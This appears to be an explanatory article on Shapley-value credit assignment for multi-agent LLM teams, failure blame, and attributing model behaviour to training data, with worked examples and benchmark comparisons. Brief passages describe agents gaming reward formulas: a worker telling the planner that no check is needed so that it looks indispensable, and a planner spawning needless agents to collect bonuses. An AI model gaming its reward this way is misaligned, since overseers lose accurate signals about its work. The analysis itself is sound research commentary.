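This sum gives the actual team of n agents a weight of only 1/n. In a team of four, three-quarters of the weight falls on smaller teams that never do the task.

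Suppose a research agent scores 6 alone, and a second agent can either check its sources or repeat its research. Checking scores 0 alone but raises the team's score to 10. Repeating the research also scores 6 alone but raises the team's score only to 7.

| Reward for the second agent | Checks sources | Repeats the research |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the team's score | 5 | 3.5 |
| Difference reward | 4 | 1 |
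| Shapley value | 2 | 3.5 |

An agent trained to maximize its Shapley value would repeat the research, although checking is better for the team. The two-token example in the last section went wrong for the same reason.

Under the Shapley value, two agents who do exactly the same useful work each get half the credit for it. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, argue that Shapley values discourage duplicated work because it earns almost no marginal credit, but that is true of leave-one-out scores instead.

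ShapE-GRPO can have this problem too. Ai and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a traveller who wants ideas for a weekend near Seattle. Three national parks make a poor list because someone who dislikes the outdoors will reject them all, so replacing one with a tour of the Boeing factory could help. Suppose 60% of travellers would accept any of the parks, and another 15% would accept only the factory tour.

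When the list already has two parks, adding a third leaves the chance of success at 60%, while adding the tour raises it to 75%. But the third park's Shapley value is 0.6/3 = 0.20 and the tour's is 0.15, so training on these values would favour the third park. Leave-one-out scores, which are 0 for the third park and 0.15 for the tour, would favour the tour, as would GRPO's shared reward. Shapley values would also favour the tour if 25% of travellers wanted it, so the problem arises mainly when the less popular option appeals to few people.

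Equal shares give the right incentive in both examples, but they make learning noisy because each agent's reward also depends on everyone else's choices. An agent that does nothing gets as much as the others. Difference rewards remove some of this noise by giving up efficiency, a small loss when there is no real money to divide.

The guarantee of difference rewards covers only one agent changing its behaviour at a time. If a task needs two agents and both are idle, neither can improve the result alone, so neither gets any signal to start working.

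The guarantee also requires that the comparison result not depend on the agent's behaviour, and SHARP's masking doesn't ensure this. Suppose a worker finds the right answer and tells the planner that nobody else needs to check it. With this worker's output masked, the planner has no answer and fails, so the worker's credit is 1. If the worker had recommended a check instead, another worker would have found the answer too, and the first worker's credit would be 0. The team succeeds either way, but the formula rewards the worker for making itself indispensable. This follows from the formula, and SHARP's experiments didn't measure how often it happens.

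### What the others would have done

The previous example depends on what happens to the rest of the team when an agent is removed. Suppose the planner gives a search to worker 1, who succeeds, while worker 2 stays idle. Worker 2 would have done the search equally well if asked.

| Treatment of an absent worker | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Mask its output and keep the rest of the run | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
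| Run the task again without it | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The first row shows who produced this particular answer, and the second shows how much worse the team would do without each worker if the planner could adapt. A developer who wants to cut costs needs the second row, which shows that dismissing worker 1 would do no harm. Rerunning the task without a worker also restores the incentive guarantee of difference rewards, because the result can't depend on anything that worker did.

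SHARP falls between the two rows because it lets the planner write a new answer but not send out another worker. In one example, a worker found that Ashkenazi Jews made up 92% of the world's Jews in 1931. When this result was masked, the planner noted that the tool's response was missing and guessed 85% from memory. Yang and colleagues propose replaying a run up to the absent agent's first turn, then having the remaining agents write new messages. This captures more of how they adapt but takes more computation.

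Asking a language model to predict how a run would have gone without one agent saves computation compared with rerunning the task. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with real reruns of a Minecraft planning task, using teams of up to six agents. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the smaller team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

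Besides removing agents, Lu and colleagues tried replacing their underlying models or improving their prompts. When a coordinator ran the team, removing agents concentrated the credit on a few essential ones, while replacing their models spread it much more evenly. A team can't function without its coordinator, but it may do just as well with a different model in that role.

These differences mattered when Lu and colleagues used several kinds of credit to choose one agent whose prompt they would improve. Choosing by Shapley values based on removing agents led to an average success rate of 44.2%. When credit was based on the prompt improvement itself, the rate was 49.1% with Shapley values and 48.0% with leave-one-out scores. Whether credit was based on removing agents or improving prompts therefore mattered more than averaging over coalitions. With credit based on prompt improvement, leave-one-out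 scores also used 79% fewer tokens than Shapley values.

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values also ranked agents similarly across most of the teams, with an average rank correlation between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the intervention. The main exception was an office-work benchmark on which two agents had the same role. Correlations there were only 0.10 to 0.50, because each agent looked useless while the other was present.

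The choice of score can matter as much. Lu and colleagues scored a team of medical agents on diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer's model reduced the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.01.

Replacing the models of the three agents that seemed to hurt ethics most raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered it by 4.6 points. A developer who deleted agents because they seemed to hurt ethics could therefore have made the team less ethical.

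### Blaming an agent for a failure

Removing an agent is often a poor way to find out whether it caused a failure. If a team's only programmer writes faulty code, the task fails, but it would also fail without a programmer. If every coalition scores zero, every agent's Shapley value is also zero, so the programmer gets no blame.

Shapley credits can show which agent caused a failure even when the team's score is zero. Suppose one agent would succeed alone, but a second agent scores nothing alone and ruins the first one's work. Their Shapley values are +1/2 and −1/2, which correctly assigns the blame to the second agent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the credits give little guidance when the team scores zero, because they must then add up to zero. That conclusion is too strong in general, but it holds when removing agents can't rescue the task, as with the programmer.

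For failed runs, Yang and colleagues suggest finding the first message that leads the team astray and training the agent to prefer a better one. Later messages can still earn credit for trying to correct the mistake. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

Another approach is to calculate an agent's blame score by multiplying its Shapley value, as a measure of its importance to the team, by how much the result would improve if the agent performed normally (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*). This score would identify the faulty programmer if the Shapley value came from runs in which programmers usually do good work.

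The blame scores don't add up to the size of the failure, so the product no longer divides the failure among the agents. It can also misplace blame when an agent's Shapley value is negative. In the example of the agent who ruins another's work, the culprit's Shapley value is −1/2, and fixing the culprit would improve the result by 1. Its blame score would therefore be −1/2, and the formula would rank it as the agent least to blame.

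Ma and colleagues tested their full method on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. Algorithms generated some of the teams, and people built the others by hand. In the comparison methods, the language model GPT-4o read the log, either all at once or step by step.

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, hand-built teams | Right step, generated teams | Right step, hand-built teams |
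|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5% | 56.8% | 36.2% | 18.2% |

The method was much better at finding the decisive step. But on the generated teams, asking GPT-4o to read the whole log identified the right agent more often. Without Shapley values, the method's accuracy on these teams fell to 42.1% for agents and 24.5% for steps. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the failures for testing, or about 18 runs, so the drops amount to roughly one run for agents and two for steps.

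For a more practical test, Ma and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise 50 failed runs, then reran the tasks from the repaired step. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random changes. The diagnoses were clearly useful, but the test didn't separate the Shapley values' contribution from that of the other components.

Benchmarks like Who&When also assume each failure has one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts often disagree about which step caused a failure, and that repeated answers from a language model vary in a similar way. Some disagreement is reasonable. If one agent gives a vague instruction and another doesn't ask what it means, changing either step might have saved the task.

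*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests such explanations by changing the run. It has the same agent retry a step, continues from there, and measures how the chance of success changes. It uses a Shapley estimator for steps that interact. The baseline for a step is another attempt by the same agent, so a low score may mean only that the agent usually makes the same mistake. The paper validates the method on synthetic failures with known causes. This avoids the problem of disagreeing experts, but the synthetic failures may not resemble real ones.

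### Agents that bargain and teams that grow

Efficiency is easier to justify when agents have their own interests and there is a real payment to share. Shapley-Coop, a method by Hua and colleagues that Lu and colleagues mention, uses Shapley-based credit when such agents negotiate and redistribute rewards. Leave-one-out scores wouldn't work as payments, as the bakery example showed.

Some agents may still earn more by leaving a group than by accepting its Shapley split. Suppose a database agent and an analyst can earn 1 dollar together, but neither can earn anything alone. The Shapley split gives each of them half a dollar. If a second, identical analyst joins, the group still earns 1 dollar, but the database agent's share rises to 2/3 and each analyst's falls to 1/6. The database agent and one analyst now receive 5/6 of a dollar between them, so both could get more by excluding the other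 analyst and sharing the full dollar.

The example also shows why it matters who chooses the team's members. The database agent would gain by inviting the second analyst, even though this would add nothing to the group's earnings. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, notes that some planners now decide which agents to create while they work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can create up to 100 agents, and K2.6 up to 300. The usual axioms assume a fixed list of players, so they don't determine how to credit the decision to create a new one.

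Moonshot's training method for Kimi K2.5 at first gave the planner extra rewards for dividing work in parallel and for getting subtasks finished, then gradually reduced these rewards to zero so that the planner couldn't keep earning them by creating unnecessary agents. Zhang found no method that gives a planner credit for deciding not to create an agent. Estimating that credit would require comparing the actual run with one in which the planner did create the agent, and a Shapley value calculated only for the agents that exist doesn't include that comparison.

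## How do Shapley values trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

A developer can't take a training example out of a finished model without changing the rest, as they could take an agent out of a team or a candidate answer off a list, because training has mixed the example's effect with those of all the others. If a language model gives dangerous medical advice, a developer who wants to know which examples taught it to do so must either retrain it without the suspected examples or estimate the result of doing so.

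### Training again for every coalition

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley in 2019. Its players are training examples or whole data sources, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained from scratch on S.

Retraining this way is practical only for small models. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Wang, Mittal and colleagues needed about four days on an A100 GPU to train GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. If its data came from 1,000 sources and training time were proportional to the amount of data, retraining after adding each source, in a single order, would take about 2,000 GPU days, or five and a half years on one GPU. A usable estimate averages many orders. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces bad outputs of language models to their training data, calls this kind of retraining infeasible for even moderately sized models.

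Wang and colleagues add that scores computed by retraining describe the training procedure rather than any particular model. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models, and perhaps only one of them gives the dangerous advice. Scores averaged over many runs can't explain why that one does.

### One update as a small game

Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, needs only the run that produced the model. Training makes many small updates, each based on a batch of examples. Each example's gradient is the direction of parameter change that would raise the model's loss (its error) on that example fastest. The update moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the batch's combined gradient.

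In-Run Data Shapley treats each update as a separate game between the examples in the batch:

$$v_t(S) = \ell(w_t) - \ell\Bigl(w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_z\Bigr)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a test example that the developer cares about, w_t is the list of parameters before update t, g_z is the gradient of training example z, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. So v_t(S) is how far the test loss would fall if only the examples in S contributed to the update. (Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

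A batch of 100 examples has 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, but nobody has to go through them. The step is so short that the test loss changes almost in a straight line along it. The examples' effects then simply add up, and each one's credit is a product of two gradients:

$$\phi_z \approx \eta_t\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_z$$

The credit is positive if a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test example. A more accurate version takes account of how the test loss curves, using its matrix of second derivatives, H:

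$$\phi_z \approx \eta_t\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H \sum_{j} g_j$$

The sum runs over the whole batch, so this second term brings in interactions between examples.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, and its test loss is the squared distance between the parameter and 4. The batch contains a helpful example, an exact copy of it, and a mislabelled example.

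| Example | Push on the parameter | First-order credit | Second-order credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.4 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| Copy | +0.4 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| Wrong label | −0.2 | −1.60 | −1.48 |
| Total | +0.6 | 4.80 | 4.44 |

The parameter moves to 0.6 and the test loss falls from 16 to 11.56, a drop of 4.44. The first-order credits add up to more than this because they ignore how the slope flattens as the parameter approaches 4. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order formula was generally within 10% of the true change in loss and the second-order formula within 4%.

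By additivity, a training example's score for the whole run is the sum of its credits from every update that used it. Credits for several test examples can be summed in the same way. By efficiency, the credits of all the training examples add up to the total fall in test loss during training, apart from the approximation error.

The other axioms matter less here than the name "Shapley" suggests. With the first-order formula, the players don't interact, so the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score for each update are identical. Wang and colleagues point out that this formula also matches an existing score, TracIn-Ideal, whose inventors didn't start from game theory. With the second-order formula, only pairs interact, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values still agree because both split a pair's joint effect equally.

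### A pretraining run with the scores switched on

Computing a separate gradient for every example would slow training greatly, so Wang and colleagues avoid doing it. In a simple layer, an example's gradient is the product of two short lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs. The dot product of two examples' gradients therefore equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals, and ordinary training already calculates both lists. With the test example in the batch, first-order scores take almost no extra time to compute. Second-order scores roughly double the training time.

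However, the developer has to choose the test examples before training. Someone who discovers an unwanted behaviour in a finished model can only approximate the scores, using copies of the model saved during training.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large text collection, after removing copyrighted material. In one experiment, they had GPT-4 rewrite a training text, used the result as the test example, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. After a light paraphrase, it ranked first. After a heavy one, its average rank was 32 under In-Run Data Shapley, 39 under influence functions (which use the trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example), and 1.6 under BM25, which only matches words. When the test example was a new text on a similar topic, the ranks were 142, 292 and 20,917.

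Wang and colleagues conclude that some data owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks aren't enough to support this conclusion. Ranking 142nd out of 320,000 shows that a text is among the most relevant, but a royalty depends on the size of its credit, which could be tiny.

The scores also changed during training. For a test text about mathematics, scientific papers from ArXiv received a share of the credit far larger than their share of the data. General web pages helped in the first few updates, briefly hurt, and then contributed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues think the web pages taught the model basic grammar and common knowledge early on. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores overall, and a new model trained without them reached the same test loss as the original in about 25% fewer updates.

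### Two copies at different times

In the table above, the second-order term hardly shares credit between the helpful example and its copy, although Wang and colleagues say that it does so for similar examples. The helpful example gets 2.96 with its copy present and would have got 3.12 without it. Within a single short update, two copies together get nearly twice as much credit as one would alone, because both contribute to it.

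Copies of the same text reduce each other's credit more when they appear at different times. Suppose the test loss is again the squared distance to 4, and the same text appears in two successive updates that each halve the distance. The loss falls from 16 to 4, then from 4 to 1.

| Rule | First copy | Second copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley value, training again without the absent copies | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
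| Leave-one-out score | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If either update is missing, the other still lowers the loss to 4. Under retraining, the copies are therefore interchangeable, and symmetry gives them equal credit. In-Run Data Shapley instead starts each update from the parameters that the full run had reached. It values the second copy at 3, though training on that copy alone would have lowered the loss by 12. The copies aren't interchangeable in this v, so the unequal values don't violate the symmetry axiom. But this v doesn't describe models that could be trained on fewer examples.

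Which row to use depends on the question. In-Run scores show when the model improved during training. They would be an odd basis for paying two authors of the same text, because the author whose copy came first in the random shuffle would be paid more. A developer who wants to know what deleting one copy would do needs the last row.

Some of the same researchers studied that last question in large models. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) define a leave-one-out score for an example at a particular training step. The score is the change in the final loss when the example is removed from that one update and the rest of training is replayed in the same order. They estimate it by following the example's effect forward through the remaining updates.

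In a Pythia-410M language model trained on 1% of the Pile, examples from a very short period at the start of training had a large effect on the final model, those from a long middle stretch had little, and influence rose again towards the end. Early gradients are large, so the first updates have a lasting effect. Examples from the middle lose influence because later examples cover the same material, so a text about quantum computing matters less if many others on the topic follow it.

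Influence functions can't show how an example's effect depends on when it appeared in training. They are computed only from the final model, so identical examples get identical scores regardless of when they appeared. This satisfies the symmetry axiom, but timing matters for large language models, which are often trained on each text only once and whose developers may deliberately put certain data at the end.

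### Credits for the wrong optimizer

The In-Run formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradients, m, and of their squares, u, and moves the parameter by

$$-\eta_t\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{u}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore takes smaller steps relative to its gradient.

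Adam's rescaling of gradients can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose gradients are typically around 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, and moving either parameter by one unit helps the test example equally. Example A pushes only the first parameter, with a gradient of 10, and example B pushes only the second, with a gradient of 0.5. Under plain gradient descent, A gets 20 times as much credit as B. If we ignore Adam's averaging and divide each gradient by its typical size, A's push becomes 1 and B's becomes 5, so B gets five times as much credit as A.

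*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that pruned layers) adapts the method to Adam. Adam's update isn't a sum of separate effects, because each example also changes the update's denominator. Ding and colleagues treat the averages left by earlier updates as fixed, which makes the effects of the examples in a batch approximately additive again. They then replace the denominator with a linear approximation so that the dot-product shortcut still works. Training GPT-2 small while computing these scores ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

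They report several correlations between scores derived for plain gradient descent and scores for Adam, and these measure different things.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Data Shapley by retraining: plain descent against Adam | 0.06 |
| In-Run scores from separate runs: plain descent against Adam | 0.11 |
| Plain-descent formula against the true effect of single Adam updates | 0.84 |
| Adam formula against the true effect of single Adam updates | 0.999 |

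The top two rows compare separate training runs, so they mix the optimizer's effect with ordinary variation between runs. Comparing two Adam runs with different seeds would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The 0.84 better indicates how wrong the old formula is within one run, and it is a much milder failure than the 0.11 in Ding and colleagues' abstract.

The old formula did worse in a search test, in which Ding and colleagues trained the small model DistilGPT-2 and looked for the source of rewritten texts among about 1,000 candidates. For a light paraphrase, the source's average rank was 6.6 with the Adam formula and 150 with the old one. Yet Wang and colleagues had used the old formula as a stand-in for Adam, and it ranked the source first among 320,000. The models, data and amount of training all differed, so it isn't clear how often the old formula fails this badly.

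As printed, the new formula credits an example with the whole numerator of the Adam update, including the momentum left over from earlier batches. An example with a gradient of zero would then get credit for other examples' contributions, which the null-player axiom is supposed to prevent. Subtracting the update that Adam would have made without any new gradient would fix this.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also provide independent evidence that the optimizer matters. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, they removed examples from single updates, replayed the rest of training with AdamW, and compared the changes in final loss with two sets of predictions. This tests leave-one-out scores, not Shapley values. The table shows the rank correlations.

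| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every setting, but on Llama at the higher learning rate even the matched formula predicted little. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to linear approximations, whose errors accumulate over the updates between an example and the end of training. In-Run Data Shapley estimates an example's effect over only one update, so it avoids most of this error and can reach a correlation of 0.999. For the same reason, that figure doesn't show how well the method would predict the effect of removing an example on the finished model.

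### Nine training runs instead of 511

The work closest to alignment gives credit to whole datasets of human or AI preferences. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a base model and nine sources of preference data. Each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Exact Shapley values would normally require a separately trained model for each of the 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty coalitions of sources, but the paper's method needs only nine trained models.

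Their shortcut works for methods such as DPO and IPO, which train a model directly on preferences without a separate reward model. These methods compare the model π with a reference model π₀, usually the model before training. For a prompt x and response y, write

$$f(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This is how much training has raised the response's log-probability. The loss depends only on the difference in f between the preferred and the rejected response. The derivation has four steps.

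1. The reference model appears in the loss only through f. So the best f for source i, call it fᵢ, is the same whatever reference model training starts from, apart from a constant for each prompt.
2. Train on the sources one after another, each time using the latest model as the new reference. Source i then adds fᵢ to the log-probabilities, wherever it comes in the sequence.
3. After training on every source in S, the log-probability of a response is its value in the base model plus the sum of the fᵢ, again apart from a constant for each prompt. The order of the sources makes no difference.
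4. Training the base model on source i alone reveals fᵢ, so nine such models supply everything.

The score of a response for any coalition is therefore

$$s_S(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S} \bigl[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where πᵢ is the model trained only on source i. For example, suppose the base model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B. One source alone makes A four times as likely as B, and another makes A half as likely as B. With both sources, A is 4 × 1/2 = 2 times as likely.

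The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that each source determines a unique fᵢ for every possible response. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and real training stops early. Tamine and colleagues therefore tested the result on SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 models. They split the UltraFeedback dataset into nine sources by where its prompts came from, then trained models on coalitions of three, six and nine sources in three different orders.

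For each held-out pair of responses, they measured the gap between the two log-probabilities. Retraining with a new random seed also changes these gaps, so the size of that change serves as a baseline. Changing the order of the sources, or using the formula instead of training on the coalition, never changed the gaps by more than twice as much as a new seed did. This is good evidence for the shortcut, but an error of up to twice the seed noise could still hide the difference between two sources of similar value.

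The test compares the formula with models trained on one source after another, but developers often mix their sources and train once, which can give a different result. IPO trains a model to widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected response by a fixed amount relative to the reference model. If that amount is 1, training on a dataset and then on an exact copy of it widens the gap by 2, because the model from the first round becomes the reference for the second. Training once on both copies mixed together widens it by only 1.

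So copies of the same data don't always split the credit that one copy would get alone. If the base model favours a worse answer by 1.5, one copy isn't enough to change its choice, but two are. Each copy then gets half the credit, like Dana and Eli with their two keys, whereas a single copy would get none. A contributor could gain by submitting the same data twice.

### Three reward models, three totals

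To calculate credits, Tamine and colleagues generated a fixed set of candidate responses for each held-out prompt. They used each coalition's scores to pick a winner from each set, and the coalition's value was the average rating a reward model gave its winners. They did this with three reward models (Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM), after putting the models' ratings on a common scale.

For Qwen2.5, sources with high Shapley values under one reward model tended to receive credit under the others. Most of the sources derived from FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, had values close to zero. The values of ShareGPT and UltraChat, two sources of chat data, differed noticeably from the rest mainly under UltraRM. UltraRM is the least independent of the three reward models because it comes from the same project as UltraFeedback, which supplied all nine sources.

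Under the efficiency axiom, the credits add up to a different total for each judge, and Tamine and colleagues state that a source's value depends on the chosen test. A developer who wants to know which source made a model less honest needs a coalition value that measures honesty.

The method also only ranks existing responses. It can't write a new one token by token, because that would require the probability of each next token, and the formula gives probabilities only for complete responses. If a source taught the model a new kind of harmful answer and no candidate contains it, the method assigns that source no blame. Deliberately including harmful candidates would help, but the developer has to think of them first.

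### How the scores compare with influence functions

Influence functions are the main alternative for large models. For a training example z, the usual formula is

$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

with all the gradients taken at the final model. H is now the second derivative of the whole training loss, and researchers have to approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. The approach estimates a leave-one-out score, so it doesn't try to divide a total. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate in larger networks.

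In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on three models. They removed 50 training passages one at a time, replayed training, and checked how well each method had ranked the effects on 64 test passages.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW formula, all parameters | 0.85 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW formula, sample of parameters | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
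| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Deng and colleagues' AdamW formula beat influence functions on every model, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it was also about 20 times faster. But each training run had only 16 updates, and their results suggest that accuracy would fall in longer runs.

Liu and colleagues describe In-Run Data Shapley but don't test it. This benchmark uses leave-one-out scores as the correct answers, so it wouldn't suit the method. In the example of the two copies, In-Run scores of 12 and 3 would count as wrong because the leave-one-out scores are 3 and 3.

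*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether methods are useful in practice. It also left out In-Run Data Shapley, but included the most similar method, the dot product of two gradients at a single stage of training. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe refusals of harmful requests. The scores below are for Llama 3.2 1B, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

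| Method | Harmless conversations only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often flagged refusals as unsafe examples, since both discuss the same harmful topics. A classifier that used only the text did far better. Developers have little reason to use gradients for this task unless they don't know in advance what kind of bad data to look for.

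Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that word matching would no longer reveal the answer. On the same Llama model, comparing only the directions of gradients placed 58% of the relevant texts in the top 50 results. The figure was 55% for comparing internal representations, 49% for influence functions, 47% for the dot product and 24% for word matching.

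On both tasks, methods that ignore gradient length mostly beat those that use it. Length matters for the efficiency axiom because an example with a long gradient moves the model further, and credits that ignore this won't add up to the fall in loss. But using length can also put unrelated examples with long gradients at the top of every list, which is a bigger problem for a developer who only needs a ranking.

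Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that adding up the scores of several documents doesn't give the effect of the group. Efficiency guarantees the right total only for all the players together. In the example of the two copies, the first has an In-Run credit of 12, but removing it would lower the total by only 3.

Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which treating whole documents as the players caused much of the difficulty in tracing a model's behaviour to its data. Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to trace toxic language in a small Pythia model to its training documents. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed common function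 words, stray rude words in harmless articles, and toxic passages. When Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning the worst 2%, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

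## Should training data be kept or dropped by Shapley score?

Developers often have more data than they can train on, or suspect that some of it is harmful. They usually choose what to keep by top-score selection, which means scoring every example and keeping as many of the highest-scoring ones as the budget allows. Dropping the lowest-scoring examples is the same method with a larger budget.

Keeping the training examples with the highest Shapley scores gives the set of that size with the largest total score. This method assumes that a set's value equals the sum of its members' scores. The efficiency axiom guarantees this only for the full dataset, but selection always keeps a smaller set.

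In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked why some studies found that selecting the top-scoring data clearly beat choosing at random, while others found no advantage. James Zou, who had introduced Data Shapley with Ghorbani, was a co-author.

### Three clients in two worlds

The simplest example has three clients who each hold training data for a shared model. Test questions come equally from three sources, A, B and C, and the model answers a question correctly if its training data covers the question's source. In the first case, each client holds a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold A and B, and client 3 holds C.

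| Clients used for training | Accuracy if each holds one source | Accuracy if clients 1 and 2 hold the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 with either 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each client | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second world, client 3 always adds 1/3, and the other two split the remaining 2/3. The Shapley scores are the same in both worlds, but a developer who can keep only two clients can choose any pair in the first and needs client 3 in the second.

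A small change makes picking the top-scoring clients worse than picking at random. Suppose that in the second world only 30% of the questions come from C. The two clients with identical data now score 0.35 each and C scores 0.30, so the developer picks those two and gets 70% accuracy. Either of the other two pairs would reach 100%, so a random pair would average 90%.

### No better than guessing, over all possible games

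Wang and colleagues prove a formal version of this, using the kind of hypothesis test that Bilodeau and colleagues applied to feature scores. The null hypothesis is that one set of training data, S₁, is at least as good as another, S₂, and the test uses only the Shapley values. Over all possible games, the test's specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. This is the same bound that holds for feature scores.

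For any list of Shapley scores and any two different sets S₁ and S₂, neither empty nor complete, the proof constructs two games with exactly those scores, one in which S₁ is better and one in which S₂ is. It uses games in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains exactly one member of some group T, and 0 otherwise. If T has at least two members, such a game is in the null space described earlier, so adding any multiple of it doesn't change the scores. If S₁ contains exactly one member of T and S₂ doesn't, adding a large enough multiple makes S₁ better than S₂, and subtracting a large enough multiple makes it worse.

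Wang and colleagues prove the same for leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf value, so giving up the efficiency axiom doesn't help.

The theorem covers every possible game, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. It also assumes that the developer has only the scores. A developer who estimated the scores by retraining has already measured the accuracy of thousands of subsets and could use those measurements directly. The assumption is more realistic for large models, where shortcuts can produce scores without retraining.

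### When the top scores are the right ones

Keeping the examples with the highest Shapley scores works when some examples are worse than others whatever else is in the training set. Suppose a dataset has 700 clean examples and 300 mislabelled ones, and replacing a mislabelled example with a clean one never lowers accuracy. Every clean example then scores at least as high as every mislabelled one. The 700 clean examples are also the best set of that size, because any other set of 700 can be turned into it by swapping mislabelled examples for clean ones, without losing accuracy. This guarantee applies only to keeping exactly 700 examples, and doesn't help with picking the best 100 of the clean ones.

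A second result covers every budget, for games of the form

$$v(S) = f\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Bigr)$$

where each example has a fixed weight w and f never decreases. Wang and colleagues call these monotonically transformed modular functions. One comes from a kernel classifier answering a single test question. Each training example votes for its own label, with more weight if it resembles the question, and the answer is correct if the right label wins. An example that votes more strongly for the right label is at least as useful in any company.

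This can fail when there are many questions. In the 30% version of the clients' second world, client 2 is worth more than client 3 when each is alone but less when each is combined with client 1, so no fixed weights can produce both rankings.

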